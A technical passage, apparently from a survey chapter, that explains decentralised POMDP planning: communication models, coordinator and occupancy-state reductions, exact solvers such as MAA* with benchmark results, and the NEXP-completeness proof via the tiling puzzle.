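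The differences in return are small compared with the reported spread of about 0.4 to 0.5, so they are weak evidence that the new method achieves a higher return. The agents still made inconsistent choices a quarter of the time, even with many more messages. One likely reason is the threshold, which let an agent select a joint action that it considered only 20 per cent likely to be the best. The full-sharing benchmark is also weaker than an ideal central controller, because it plans a fixed sequence of actions without allowing for what the agents will observe as they act.

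### When agents are only sometimes in contact

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models agents that move in and out of contact. Its semi-decentralised POMDP adds a probability distribution over how long each agent must wait before it can next share information. Agents in contact pool their histories on a common "blackboard" and follow a joint policy, while the others follow local policies. The waiting time can depend on the state and on the agents' actions, so an agent may move just to regain contact.

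The model is a Dec-POMDP if the agents are never in contact and a multiagent POMDP if they always are. It also covers fixed delays and messages that incur a penalty. Finding an optimal policy is still NEXP-complete. The paper describes the model as equivalent to the multiagent POMDP, but this can't mean the two have the same optimal value, since full contact yields more reward in most of the paper's tests.

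They computed optimal policies for several standard problems and a new one, in which an aircraft and a ship take a patient to hospital.

| Problem | Steps | When the agents can share | Never in contact | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 75% chance if both listen | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting | 5 | when at the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing | 4 | when both are in a marked area | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
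| Mars, survey sites | 6 | near the same unfinished survey site | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Mars, drill sites | 6 | near the same unfinished drill site | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | when one has arrived and the other is a cell away | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

Agents in occasional contact achieve 96 per cent of the fully centralised value in the medical evacuation problem, but only 57 per cent in the tiger problem. In the firefighting problem, even constant contact adds very little value. The two Mars problems differ only in where the agents can talk. One agent can survey a site alone, but drilling requires both agents at once. Over six steps, contact at the survey sites adds no value, while contact at the drill sites adds almost as much as constant contact.

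## How a joint policy is computed before the agents act

Before the agents act, a planner chooses a rule for each agent that gives an action for every local history. The planner can't choose the actions themselves, because the best actions depend on observations that nobody has made yet. For the two rescuers with a penalty of 2, the planner gives both the rule "follow your signal" and takes no part in the rescue itself.

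The most direct method is to evaluate every joint policy and keep the best. A three-step policy tree for the tiger problem has seven nodes with three possible actions at each, so each agent can choose from 3⁷ = 2,187 trees and the team from about 4.8 million pairs. With four steps, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Better methods turn the team's problem into one with a single decision maker, or rule out most of the pairs without evaluating them.

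### A coordinator who sees what everyone sees

Agents often have some information in common. They may all hear the same broadcast, for example, or learn each other's observations after a delay. In 2013, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis used this to turn a team problem into a POMDP. They divided each agent's knowledge into common information c, which every agent has, and private information pᵢ, and imagined a coordinator who sees only c. Each step then goes as follows:

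1. The coordinator chooses a prescription γᵢ for each agent, which is a rule that maps every possible value of pᵢ to an action.
2. Each agent applies its prescription to its actual private information and takes the action aᵢ = γᵢ(pᵢ).
3. The state changes, the agents receive new observations, and some information may become common.
4. The coordinator updates a belief about the state and everyone's private information, using the new common information and the earlier prescriptions.

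The coordinator's problem is a POMDP in which the hidden state includes the agents' private information and each action is a set of prescriptions. It has the same optimal value as the team's problem because any coordinator policy ψ gives the agents the local policies πᵢ(c, pᵢ) = ψᵢ(c)(pᵢ), and any local policies give the coordinator a set of prescriptions in the same way. Garrido-Merchán therefore classes the method as an exact reduction, not just an analogy.

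Suppose a dispatcher radios the same message to both rescuers. It names a door and is marked either "confirmed", in which case it is right 90 per cent of the time, or "unconfirmed", in which case it is right 70 per cent of the time. The message is common information, and the rescuers' own signals are private and independent of it given the victim's position. With a penalty of 2 for splitting up, these are the best prescriptions after a message that names the left door:

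| Prescriptions | Value if unconfirmed | Value if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both go left | 4 | 8 |
| Both follow their own signals | 5.36 | 5.36 |
| One goes left, the other follows its signal | 4.24 | 6.48 |

The coordinator should tell both rescuers to follow their own signals after an unconfirmed message and to go to the named door after a confirmed one.

At run time, each agent has the common information, the model and the coordinator's policy, so it can do the coordinator's calculation itself and no separate coordinator is needed. If the agents have agreed how to break ties, they all reach the same belief and the same list of prescriptions. Each agent then applies its own prescription to its private information. Each rescuer therefore knows which rule the other is using, but not which door the other will choose. Roth's agents also coordinated by all doing the same calculation, but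 they had to ignore their own evidence until one of them sent a message, whereas agents with prescriptions can use theirs immediately.

The method helps most when the agents have little private information. If each agent in the tiger problem learns what the other heard one step late, only the latest sound each heard is private. A prescription then assigns one of three actions to each of two possible sounds, so each agent has 9 prescriptions and there are 81 pairs. With a two-step delay, there are 6,561 pairs. If the agents share everything immediately, they have no private information and a prescription is just an action.

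If the agents share no information, the coordinator receives none at run time, and its prescriptions have to cover entire local histories. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, note that many problems have no common information to exploit. For these they cite the "designer's approach", which dates back to a 1973 paper by Witsenhausen and computes the entire joint policy from the model alone.

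### The occupancy state

A planner who expects no information at run time can do the whole calculation in advance. At each step t, the planner chooses a joint decision rule δₜ, which consists of one prescription per agent from local histories to actions. To predict the results, the planner keeps track of the occupancy state

ζₜ(s, h) = Pr(s, h | b₀, δ₀, …, δₜ₋₁).

This is the probability that the state is s and the joint history is h at step t, given the starting distribution and the rules chosen so far. For the two rescuers, just before they choose a door, it has eight entries:

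| | Both signals left | First left, second right | First right, second left | Both signals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim left** | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Victim right** | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The first entry is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, the probability that the victim is on the left and both signals are right. The planner can fill in the table without seeing a signal because every number comes from the model, and the table stays the same whichever case occurs. A rescuer who has received a signal knows more than the planner. If the first rescuer's signal is "left", that rescuer can keep the four entries that agree with it and divide them by their sum, 0.5. The first entry then becomes 0.64.

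Two formulas are enough to plan with occupancy states. The expected reward for using rule δ is

ρ(ζ, δ) = Σₛ Σₕ ζ(s, h) R(s, δ(h)),

and the next occupancy state is

ζ′(s′, hao) = Σₛ ζ(s, h) P(s′ | s, a) O(o | a, s′), where a = δ(h).

When the pump operator updated a belief, the result depended on whether the light came on. The occupancy update keeps an entry for every possible observation, so the present occupancy state and the chosen rule completely determine the next one. The planner therefore has a deterministic MDP. Its states are continuous because each is a list of probabilities, and its optimal values satisfy

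Vₜ(ζ) = max over δ of [ρ(ζ, δ) + Vₜ₊₁(ζ′)],

with a value of zero after the last step.

Dibangoye and co-authors proved in 2013 that an optimal policy for this MDP is also an optimal joint policy for the Dec-POMDP. A joint policy's value is the sum of its expected rewards at each step, and earlier rules affect later rewards only through the occupancy state, so the planner can ignore the rules themselves.

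The optimal value is a piecewise-linear and convex function of the occupancy state. In the rescuers' problem, the value of each of the sixteen pairs of rules is a weighted sum of the eight entries in the occupancy state, with the rewards as weights. The optimal value is the largest of these sums, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex. A solver that has evaluated a plan at one occupancy state therefore has a lower bound on the optimal value at every other occupancy state for that step.

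The reduction requires a known model because the planner needs the transition and observation probabilities to update the occupancy state. The reduced problem is still large, and *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as computational. By the tenth step of the tiger problem, an agent could have heard any of 512 sequences of sounds. The occupancy state can then have 2 × 512² = 524,288 entries, and each agent has 3⁵¹² possible decision rules for that step alone.

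A planner can reduce the work by merging local histories that lead to the same belief about the state and the other agents' histories. If both agents have only listened so far, the observation histories "left, right" and "right, left" are equivalent, so the policy can assign the same action to both histories, as the three-step tree shown earlier does.

In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024), the planner chooses one agent's rule at a time, although the agents still act simultaneously. If the plan for later steps is fixed, the planner can find the best action for each of that agent's histories separately. At the tenth step of the tiger problem, this means 512 choices among three actions instead of one choice among 3⁵¹² rules. The planner repeats this for each later plan under consideration. However, the planning problem has n times as many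 steps for n agents, and the occupancy state still grows exponentially with time. Given an hour on the box-pushing problem over 100 steps, the method found a policy with a value of 2,366, while the same algorithm choosing all the rules at once reached 1,895.

Dibangoye and colleagues describe an exact solver that uses upper and lower bounds on the optimal value. It starts from the first occupancy state and at each step picks the rule that looks best according to the upper bounds, tightening them as it goes. When it reaches the last step, it works back along the same path and raises the lower bounds. It repeats these passes until the two bounds meet at the first occupancy state.

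### Building policies from the last step backwards

In 2004, Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein published an exact algorithm that applies dynamic programming directly to policy trees. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, set out its steps. It begins with trees for the last step, which are single actions, and makes them one step deeper in each round:

1. For each agent, build every tree that has an action at the root and one of the agent's existing trees below each observation.
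2. Compute each new tree's value for every combination of a state and the other agents' trees.
3. Delete the dominated trees, which are never better than the alternatives, and repeat until no agent has any left to delete.

After T − 1 rounds, the trees cover all T steps. The planner then evaluates each remaining combination of trees, using b₀ as the starting distribution, and picks the best.

Without deletions, the number of trees per agent in the tiger problem would grow from 3 to 27, then 2,187, then about 14 million. Deleting a tree early also removes every larger tree that would have contained it. Step 3 repeats because once the other agents have lost some trees, each agent has fewer possibilities to prepare for, and more of its own trees may become dominated.

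The test for dominance has to allow for an agent's uncertainty. A tree is dominated if a single replacement, either another tree or a fixed random mix of trees, does at least as well in every combination of a state and the other agents' trees, which a linear programme can check. The formula that Karabulut and Braun print is too permissive because it allows a different replacement in each combination. In the last step of the tiger problem, it would delete listening, because an agent that knew where the tiger was and what its partner was about to do could always do better by opening a door. But if the agent has no idea where the tiger is and its partner listens, opening a door earns −46 on average and listening earns −2.

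Deleting a dominated tree is safe if the test for dominance is correct, because an agent could use the replacement wherever that tree would have appeared without lowering the team's value. If the replacement is a random mix of trees, at least one of them does as well as the mix.

The algorithm is general enough to work when each agent has its own reward, but Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein note in *MAA\** (2012, first presented in 2005) that it can't take advantage of a shared reward or a known starting distribution. Because the algorithm works backwards, it has to keep trees for situations that no sensible first steps would lead to. It runs out of memory on larger problems.

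### Searching from the first step forwards

Szer and colleagues proposed multi-agent A* (MAA*), which starts from the first step instead. It adapts A*, a standard method for finding the best path through a tree of choices. Each node of the search tree is a joint policy for the first t steps. Its score is

F = (exact value of the first t steps) + (upper bound on what the remaining steps can add).

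The search repeatedly extends the highest-scoring node by one step. It stops when the highest score belongs to a complete joint policy. That score is the policy's exact value, and no unfinished policy can lead to a better one because no unfinished policy has a higher upper bound.

The bounds come from easier problems. Suppose someone told the agents the true state after t steps. This could not reduce what they are able to earn, since they could ignore it. Szer and colleagues therefore compute the probability of each state after t steps and take a weighted average of the best values from those states. They suggest three ways to obtain these values:

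- Let the agents see the state at every later step as well, which gives an MDP. This is the quickest to solve but has the loosest bound.
- Let them pool their observations from then on, which gives a POMDP.
- Let them carry on separately, which gives a shorter Dec-POMDP. Multi-agent A* can solve this by calling itself, and the bound is the tightest of the three.

In the three-step tiger problem, the most that the last two steps can add depends on what the agents are assumed to know. In the MDP, they always know which door is safe and earn 20 per step, so the last two steps add at most 40. If they learn the tiger's position only once, they can earn 20 by opening the safe door. The tiger's position is then redrawn, and the best they can do is listen, for a reward of −2, so the last two steps add at most 18.

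| First joint action | Expected reward | Score with the MDP bound | Score with the tightest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | 38 | 16 |
| Both open the same door | −15 | 25 | 3 |
| One opens a door, the other listens | −46 | −6 | −28 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −60 | −82 |

The best joint policy is worth 5.19, so the search never has to extend a node with a lower score. With either the MDP bound or the tightest bound, it can ignore every policy in which the agents start by opening different doors. Only the tightest bound also lets it ignore policies in which they start by opening the same door. There are two such starts, one for each door, and each has 81 possible second steps, so the tightest bound should avoid 162 evaluations. Szer and colleagues report exactly this difference, with 105,228 joint policies evaluated using the MDP bound and 105,066 using the tightest.

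On the four-step tiger problem, the search with the MDP bound evaluated about 945 million joint policies, or roughly one in 218,000 of those possible. It took several hours and found an optimal value of 4.80. Szer and colleagues believed theirs was the first general exact algorithm to solve this problem. The search also finds good policies long before it can prove them optimal. On a four-step problem in which two stations share a broadcast channel, it found the optimal policy within a few minutes.

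### Deciding one history at a time

Most of the computation in multi-agent A* comes from the last step. When the search extends a three-step joint policy in the tiger problem, each of the two agents has eight local histories and three possible actions for each, so a single node has 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, extensions.

In 2023, Koops and co-authors introduced recursive small-step multi-agent A*, which assigns an action to one local history of one agent at a time, so every node has only three extensions. According to a comparison by Al-Husseini and colleagues, the search can complete the fourth step by going down 16 levels and creating 48 nodes. The tree still has as many complete policies at the bottom, but if the first two or three assignments are bad enough, the bound rules out every complete policy that contains them.

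The algorithm saves more time by merging equivalent histories and reusing bounds. It obtains each bound by solving a shorter problem in which the agents pool their observations once and then carry on separately. It stops this calculation after a set number of steps, usually 200, and uses the best bound found so far.

### How far the solvers reach

*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) extended the method to longer horizons. One of its algorithms finds good policies quickly by limiting the agents' memory to the last few observations and discarding unpromising nodes. Another calculates upper bounds on the optimal value, and a policy whose value equals one of these bounds is optimal.

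This table combines their results for the tiger problem with those of Peralez and colleagues and of Al-Husseini and colleagues. The times, measured on different computers, are for finding the optimal value or proving the upper bound.

| Steps | Best policy found | Upper bound | Time | Value with free communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.22 | 12.22 | 1 second | 47.72 |
| 9 | 15.57 | 15.57 | 6 seconds | 53.47 |
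| 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 271 seconds | 60.51 |
| 12 | 20.76 | 20.76 | 453 seconds | – |
| 15 | 25.95 | 25.95 | 30 minutes | – |
| 20 | 30.37 | 38.28 | not solved | – |
| 50 | 81.03 | 101.32 | not solved | – |
| 100 | 170.91 | 206.44 | not solved | – |

The optimal value is known for up to 15 steps, compared with four in 2005. The value can fall when the horizon gets longer, as it does from nine steps to ten, because the agents can't stop early and even listening lowers the team's total reward by 2.

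The optimal values for 9, 12 and 15 steps are three, four and five times 5.19, so the team can do no better than repeat the three-step tree. Over 100 steps, 33 repetitions and one extra round of listening would earn 169.30, and the best policy found earns only 1.61 more. The upper bound does not rule out a much better policy, but the bound may be too loose.

Free communication roughly quadruples the ten-step value. Al-Husseini and colleagues computed the value with free communication in less than a second, but took four and a half minutes to compute the decentralised one.

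Other standard problems can be much easier. These are the best results that Koops and colleagues list for 100 steps:

| Problem | Best policy found | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 170.91 | 206.44 |
| Meeting on a grid | 75.97 | 97.56 |
| Mars rovers | 249.92 | 265.73 |
| Box pushing | 2,433.51 | 2,453.43 |
| Broadcast channel | 90.76 | 90.76 |

For the broadcast channel, the values still match at 2,000 steps, and the bound takes under 90 seconds to compute. A solver's speed depends heavily on how many histories it can merge. In the search for policies with limited memory, merging equivalent histories made the algorithm about 50 times faster on the broadcast channel. On the tiger problem, the algorithm found nothing useful to merge, and checking for equivalent histories made the search about 50 per cent slower.

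The quality of the upper bounds also varies. To bound the value over long horizons, Koops and colleagues reveal the state to the agents every few steps, which divides the problem into short pieces. The resulting bound is tight for box pushing, where the best policy comes within 1 per cent of it. In the tiger problem, knowing the state is worth so much that the method gives a bound of 437 for 100 steps, more than twice the 206 obtained by pooling the agents' observations once.

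No solver is best on every problem. Peralez and colleagues found a better policy than Koops and colleagues for the tiger problem over 20 steps (with values of 30.37 and 29.12), but a worse one for box pushing over 100 steps. The method of Peralez and colleagues approaches an optimal policy if it runs for long enough, but it doesn't measure how close its current policy is to optimal.

Some published guarantees have also turned out to be wrong. FB-HSVI, an earlier solver based on occupancy states, was supposed to come within 0.01 of the optimum. Its result for ten steps of box pushing implied that no policy could be worth more than 223.75, but Koops and colleagues found one worth 224.28.

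## Why computing an optimal joint policy is so hard

The number of joint policies is one reason why exact solvers get stuck after 15 steps of the tiger problem. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, each agent's policy tree has 7 nodes with a choice of two actions at each, which gives 2⁷ = 128 local policies. The team therefore has 128² = 16,384 joint policies, and a fourth step raises this to about a billion.

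| Steps | Choices per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 | 63 | 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general formula. An agent with |A| actions and |Ω| observations has |A| to the power (|Ω|ᵀ − 1) ÷ (|Ω| − 1) deterministic policies over T steps, and the number of joint policies for n such agents is the nth power of that. Because T is in the exponent of an exponent, the number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. Evaluating one joint policy takes far less computation. Karabulut and Braun put it at roughly |S| × |Ω|ⁿᵀ operations for n agents, which for the four-step case is 256 times the number of states.

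### Why counting policies proves nothing by itself

Many problems with a vast number of candidate solutions are easy to solve. An MDP with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ policies that assign one action to each state, but dynamic programming finds the best action for each state separately, without comparing whole policies.

The number of possible policies doesn't distinguish team problems from easier ones. Suppose a centre sees both agents' observations and chooses both their actions. With four joint actions and four joint observations, its policy over three steps must specify 21 choices, so it has 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies, compared with the team's 16,384. Yet the centre's problem is a POMDP, which belongs to PSPACE, and the team's problem is harder in the worst case.

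The centre can optimise each branch of its policy separately, because what it should do after one joint observation doesn't depend on what it would have done after a different one. The two rescuers can't do this, because the best door for each signal depends on the other rescuer's whole rule. Changing any one entry in one rescuer's local policy can change the best value of every entry in the other's.

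This explains why the obvious shortcut fails, but a cleverer one might still exist. Ruling that out requires showing that a fast method for Dec-POMDPs would also solve other problems known to be hard.

### The theorem

The central result concerns whether, given a model with m agents, a horizon T smaller than the number of states, and a number K, some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least K. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this question is NEXP-complete for every m ≥ 2, for both Dec-POMDPs and Dec-MDPs. Their first version, published in 2000, covered Dec-MDPs only for three or more agents, and their 2002 article extended the proof to two.

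The condition on the horizon matters because the input gives T in digits. "1,000,000" takes seven digits, but a policy for a million steps has to cover histories a million observations long. The input lists every state, so keeping T below the number of states keeps the histories short relative to the input. Without the condition, the problem is still NEXP-hard because it includes all the short-horizon cases, but it might be even harder. Bernstein and colleagues left the exact difficulty for arbitrary horizons open.

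### Checking a guess

Half of the theorem is that the problem is in NEXP, because a nondeterministic machine can guess a joint policy and compute its value in exponential time.

In a model with ten states, nine steps, and two agents with two actions and two observations each, a local policy needs an action for every sequence of up to eight observations. That is 511 entries per agent, so the machine guesses 1,022 actions in all. To evaluate the guess, Bernstein and colleagues treat the joint policy as that of a single agent who sees both agents' observations, and turn each joint observation sequence into a belief state. The last step has 4⁸ = 65,536 such sequences. The number of guessed actions and the number of sequences both grow exponentially with the horizon, which is within the limit.

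An ordinary computer that had to try every guess would face 2¹⁰²² of them.

### A puzzle about tiles

Most of the article is devoted to proving the other half of the theorem, that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NEXP. The proof starts from a puzzle called TILING, which earlier work had shown to be NEXP-complete. The input is a board size n, a list of tile types, and two lists of permitted neighbours, one horizontal and one vertical. The question is whether a consistent tiling exists, meaning one that covers the n × n board using only permitted neighbours and has tile type 0 on the corner square (0, 0).

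The input gives n in binary, so a board with sides of 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits to specify but has 2²⁰⁰ squares. Writing down a tiling therefore takes time exponential in the length of the input. Allen (2015) points out in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that the puzzle would be only NP-complete if the input spelled out n as a row of n marks.

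Suppose there are two types of tile, plain (type 0) and striped. Two tiles may sit side by side only if the left one is plain and the right one is striped, and vertically adjacent tiles must be the same type. A 2 × 2 board has a consistent tiling, with plain tiles on the left and striped ones on the right. A 4 × 4 board has none, because no tile may go to the right of a striped one.

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether two candidates share a consistent tiling of a board too large to inspect. The examiner puts them in separate rooms, gives each the address of one square and asks which type of tile is there. If both have the same square, their answers must match. If they have neighbouring squares, their answers must be a permitted pair, and if both have (0, 0), both must answer "plain".

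Candidates who agree on a consistent tiling beforehand will always pass. On the 4 × 4 board, no consistent tiling exists. A candidate with square (1, 0) must answer "striped" if the other candidate has (0, 0) but "plain" if the other has (2, 0), and does not know which square the other has.

### Turning the puzzle into a Dec-MDP

Bernstein and colleagues build this examination into a Dec-MDP for two agents. The translation has to run in polynomial time, so the model can't be much larger than the puzzle's short description. The state therefore can't record the two addresses, which would alone require 2⁴⁰⁰ states for a board with sides of 2¹⁰⁰. Instead, the process gives the agents the addresses digit by digit, stores almost none of the digits, and later requires the agents to repeat them.

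Let n = 2ᵏ, so that an address (a column and a row in binary) has 2k digits. The process then has five phases:

| Phase | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Select | 1 | The process randomly picks one digit position in each agent's address, fixes the digit there and remembers it. |
| Generate | 2k + 1 | Each agent receives a random address, one digit at a time. The process forgets all but the remembered digits. |
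| Query | 1 | Each agent names a tile type, and the process stores both answers. |
| Echo | 2k | Each agent repeats its address. The team loses 1 if an agent gets its remembered digit wrong. Meanwhile, the process works out whether the two squares are the same, neighbours or neither. |
| Test | 1 | The team loses 1 if the two tile types break a rule that applies to those squares. |

The process takes 12 steps for a 4 × 4 board and 404 for a 2¹⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰ board. All correct behaviour earns 0, and the threshold K is also 0. No reward is positive, so a joint policy cannot make up for a loss, and it reaches the threshold only if it makes no mistake in any situation that can occur.

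During the echo phase, the process can compare two addresses without storing them. To check whether the second agent's column number is one higher than the first's, it reads both from the last digit backwards. Adding 1 in binary turns any 1s at the end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1 and leaves the other digits unchanged, so the process only has to track which part of this pattern it has reached. It makes the comparison after the query because the agents can see the result and mustn't be able to use it to choose their tiles.

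### Why only a consistent tiling earns zero

If a consistent tiling exists, the agents can agree on it in advance, answer from it and repeat their addresses correctly. They then earn exactly 0. The time needed to find the tiling doesn't matter, since the question is only whether such a policy exists.

The harder task is to show that a joint policy worth 0 always contains a consistent tiling. Bernstein and colleagues do this in three stages.

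First, both agents must repeat their addresses correctly. The process checks this by storing one digit from each address. In a Dec-MDP, the agents' observations together must determine the state, so at least one agent has to see each stored digit. Each agent sees the digit stored from the other's address, so neither knows which of its own digits is being checked. If an agent with a 200-digit address misreports any one digit, there is a 1 in 200 chance that it is the stored one, which is enough to push the expected reward below zero.

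Second, the agents must answer from a single tiling. Each agent has seen one digit of the other's address. If that digit differs from its own in the same position, the agent knows that the squares are different. If the digits match, the squares might be the same. For a given square, any matching case for the first agent can occur together with any matching case for the second, and the test then requires both agents to give the same answer. So in matching cases, each square has one tile type, whichever agent answers and whichever digit it has seen. These answers make up a tiling of the whole board.

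Third, this tiling must be consistent. The coordinates of neighbouring squares always have at least one binary digit in common in the same position. For example, squares (1, 3) and (2, 3) have no matching digits in their column numbers, 01 and 10, but their row numbers are identical. The process sometimes stores a digit from the row number for both agents. Each agent then sees a digit that matches its own, so both answer from the single tiling, and the test compares their answers. If the tiling had a forbidden pair anywhere, the agents would lose 1 with some probability. Both agents also sometimes receive (0, 0), so the tiling must have type 0 there.

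A joint policy worth 0 therefore exists exactly when a consistent tiling does. A fast algorithm for deciding whether a Dec-MDP has such a policy could also quickly solve TILING, and with it every problem in NEXP. Adding agents whose actions have no effect extends the result to larger teams.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, give a simpler version for Dec-POMDPs, where nobody has to see the whole state. The agents always receive either the same square or neighbouring ones, without knowing which, so the process doesn't need an echo phase. On a 4 × 4 board there are 40 equally likely cases: 16 with the same square, 12 with squares side by side and 12 with one above the other. The reward is 1 for an acceptable pair of answers and −64 for an unacceptable one. A single failure lowers the average to (39 − 64) ÷ 40 ≈ −0.6, so the expected reward is positive only if the agents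 get every case right.

### What would change if the agents could talk

The proof fails if the agents can compare addresses before they answer. On the 4 × 4 board with no consistent tiling, they could both answer "plain" if they have the same square or one is above the other. If their squares are side by side, the one on the left could answer "plain" and the other "striped". They would never break a rule, even though they have no tiling to follow. Allen stresses that the reduction needs at least two agents who each know only one location.

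Free, instant communication also sharply reduces the computational complexity. It turns a Dec-MDP into an MDP, which a central planner can solve in polynomial time. With the same states, actions and rewards, the problem is intractable if the planner must instead write two separate local policies.

Letting agents send messages at a penalty to their reward doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case, because the penalty can be so high that the agents do best by never sending any. Goldman and Zilberstein, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents*, found that neither direct messages nor signals through the environment change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they studied.

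A similar jump occurs in the theory of interactive proofs, where a verifier with limited computing time and access to random numbers questions provers, who have unlimited computing power but may lie. With one prover, the verifier can check the answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that with two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can check everything in NEXP. Partially observable processes give the same two classes, PSPACE for one agent and NEXP for two.

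The second prover is useful because a lone prover can adapt each answer to the questions so far. The verifier can ask the first prover all its questions and then repeat one of them, chosen at random, to the second, who doesn't know what else the first was asked. If there are 100 questions and the second prover would answer at least one differently from the first, the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of noticing, and repeating the procedure 1,000 times makes detection almost certain. The tiling proof makes the same kind of consistency check when it gives both agents the same square. The upper bound also has the same proof in both fields, which is to guess the strategies and check them against every possible random choice.

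### What follows for algorithms

Deciding whether some joint policy achieves a given expected reward is NEXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every Dec-POMDP. This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. If EXP differs from NEXP, no exponential-time algorithm can do it either. Researchers often describe the problem as doubly exponential, which is how long it takes to try every joint policy, but nobody has proved that so much time is necessary.

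A polynomial-time conversion into a POMDP is also unlikely to exist, because it would put every problem in NEXP into PSPACE. The reductions to a coordinator's POMDP or to occupancy states are exact, but in general they produce a problem exponentially larger than the original.

The theorem rules out a fast algorithm for deciding whether the team can reach an expected reward of K, but it does not directly rule out a fast way to act optimally without knowing that reward. Suppose a polynomial-time procedure gave each agent a program that maps its local history to an action in polynomial time, and these programs were always jointly optimal. The team could then act optimally even if nobody knew its expected reward.

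Such a procedure would still have an implausible consequence, because someone could use it to answer the original question with a modest amount of memory:

1. Run the procedure to obtain the agents' programs.
2. Take one possible sequence of states and joint observations over all T steps.
3. Run each program on its own agent's observations to find the actions. Multiply the probabilities along the sequence, multiply the result by the total reward, and add it to a running total.
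4. Erase everything except the programs and the total, and go on to the next sequence.
5. After the last sequence, compare the total with K.

This takes a very long time because there are exponentially many sequences. But the computer holds only one sequence at a time, and the running total has polynomially many digits because T is less than the number of states. The calculation therefore fits into polynomial memory. An NEXP-complete problem would then belong to PSPACE, so NEXP would equal PSPACE. EXP lies between the two, so it would also equal NEXP, contrary to what most complexity theorists believe.

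This argument works even if the procedure is slow. Suppose every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy made up of short, fast programs. A nondeterministic machine could guess these programs and check them as above. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that an ordinary computer with polynomial memory can do whatever a nondeterministic one can, so NEXP would again equal PSPACE. Unless the two are equal, some Dec-POMDPs have no optimal joint policy made up of short, fast programs, however long the planner searches. In the tiling problem, for example, an optimal local policy must be able to produce the tile for any of 2²⁰⁰ squares. A short program can do this if the tiling has a simple pattern, but some boards may only have tilings with no simple pattern.

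Longer training therefore can't remove the worst case. Neural networks whose size and running time grow polynomially with the problem are short, fast programs, so they can't be optimal for every Dec-POMDP unless the classes coincide. Incentives can't remove the worst case either. If a payoff designer sets rewards and lets the agents choose their own policies, they still end up with local rules, and the argument applies to any rules that run in polynomial time, regardless of who chose them or why.

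A single agent already faces a weaker version of this limit. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that an optimal POMDP policy most likely cannot be implemented efficiently at run time, even after unlimited computation beforehand.

### Why settling for less doesn't always help

Whether the problem becomes easier when a planner accepts a near-optimal policy depends on how "near-optimal" is defined.

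Guaranteeing a result within a fixed factor of the optimum is no easier in general. In the tiling Dec-MDP, the smallest possible expected loss is zero if a consistent tiling exists and positive otherwise. An algorithm that estimated this loss to within any fixed factor would therefore return zero exactly when a consistent tiling exists, and so would solve TILING.

The tiling proof shows that it is hard to reach the optimum exactly, but not that it is hard to come within a fixed absolute margin of it. On a board with sides of 2¹⁰⁰, the two random squares are the same or relevant neighbours with a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰. Agents that repeat their addresses correctly and always answer with tile type 0 therefore lose almost nothing on average, whether or not a consistent tiling exists, so it is easy to get within 0.01 of the optimum.

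Interactive proofs don't have this weakness. In the definition that Babai and colleagues use, honest provers convince the verifier of a true statement with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ for an input of length n, while no provers can get a false one accepted with probability above 2⁻ⁿ. Even a rough estimate of the best achievable probability would therefore be enough to distinguish the two cases. The verifier gets this gap by asking for values of polynomials that encode the proof. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so an error in one place shows up nearly everywhere, whereas a single bad tile affects only a few squares.

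Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein applied this idea to teams of agents in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003). They modelled the agents as provers and showed that some of the complexity bounds hold even for approximate solutions. According to Goldman and Zilberstein's summary, even approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP remains in the NEXP range of difficulty. An algorithm can still do well on many problems, but it can't guarantee a good approximation for every problem in polynomial time.

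### When there is no last step

With an infinite horizon, the exact problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can always answer it correctly, even with unlimited time. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for POMDPs in 1999, and it applies to Dec-POMDPs because a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. Bernstein and colleagues extended the result to Dec-MDPs with two agents by taking a POMDP and adding a second agent that sees the state but whose actions have no effect. The two agents' observations together reveal the state, so the model is a Dec-MDP, but the first agent's problem is as hard as before.

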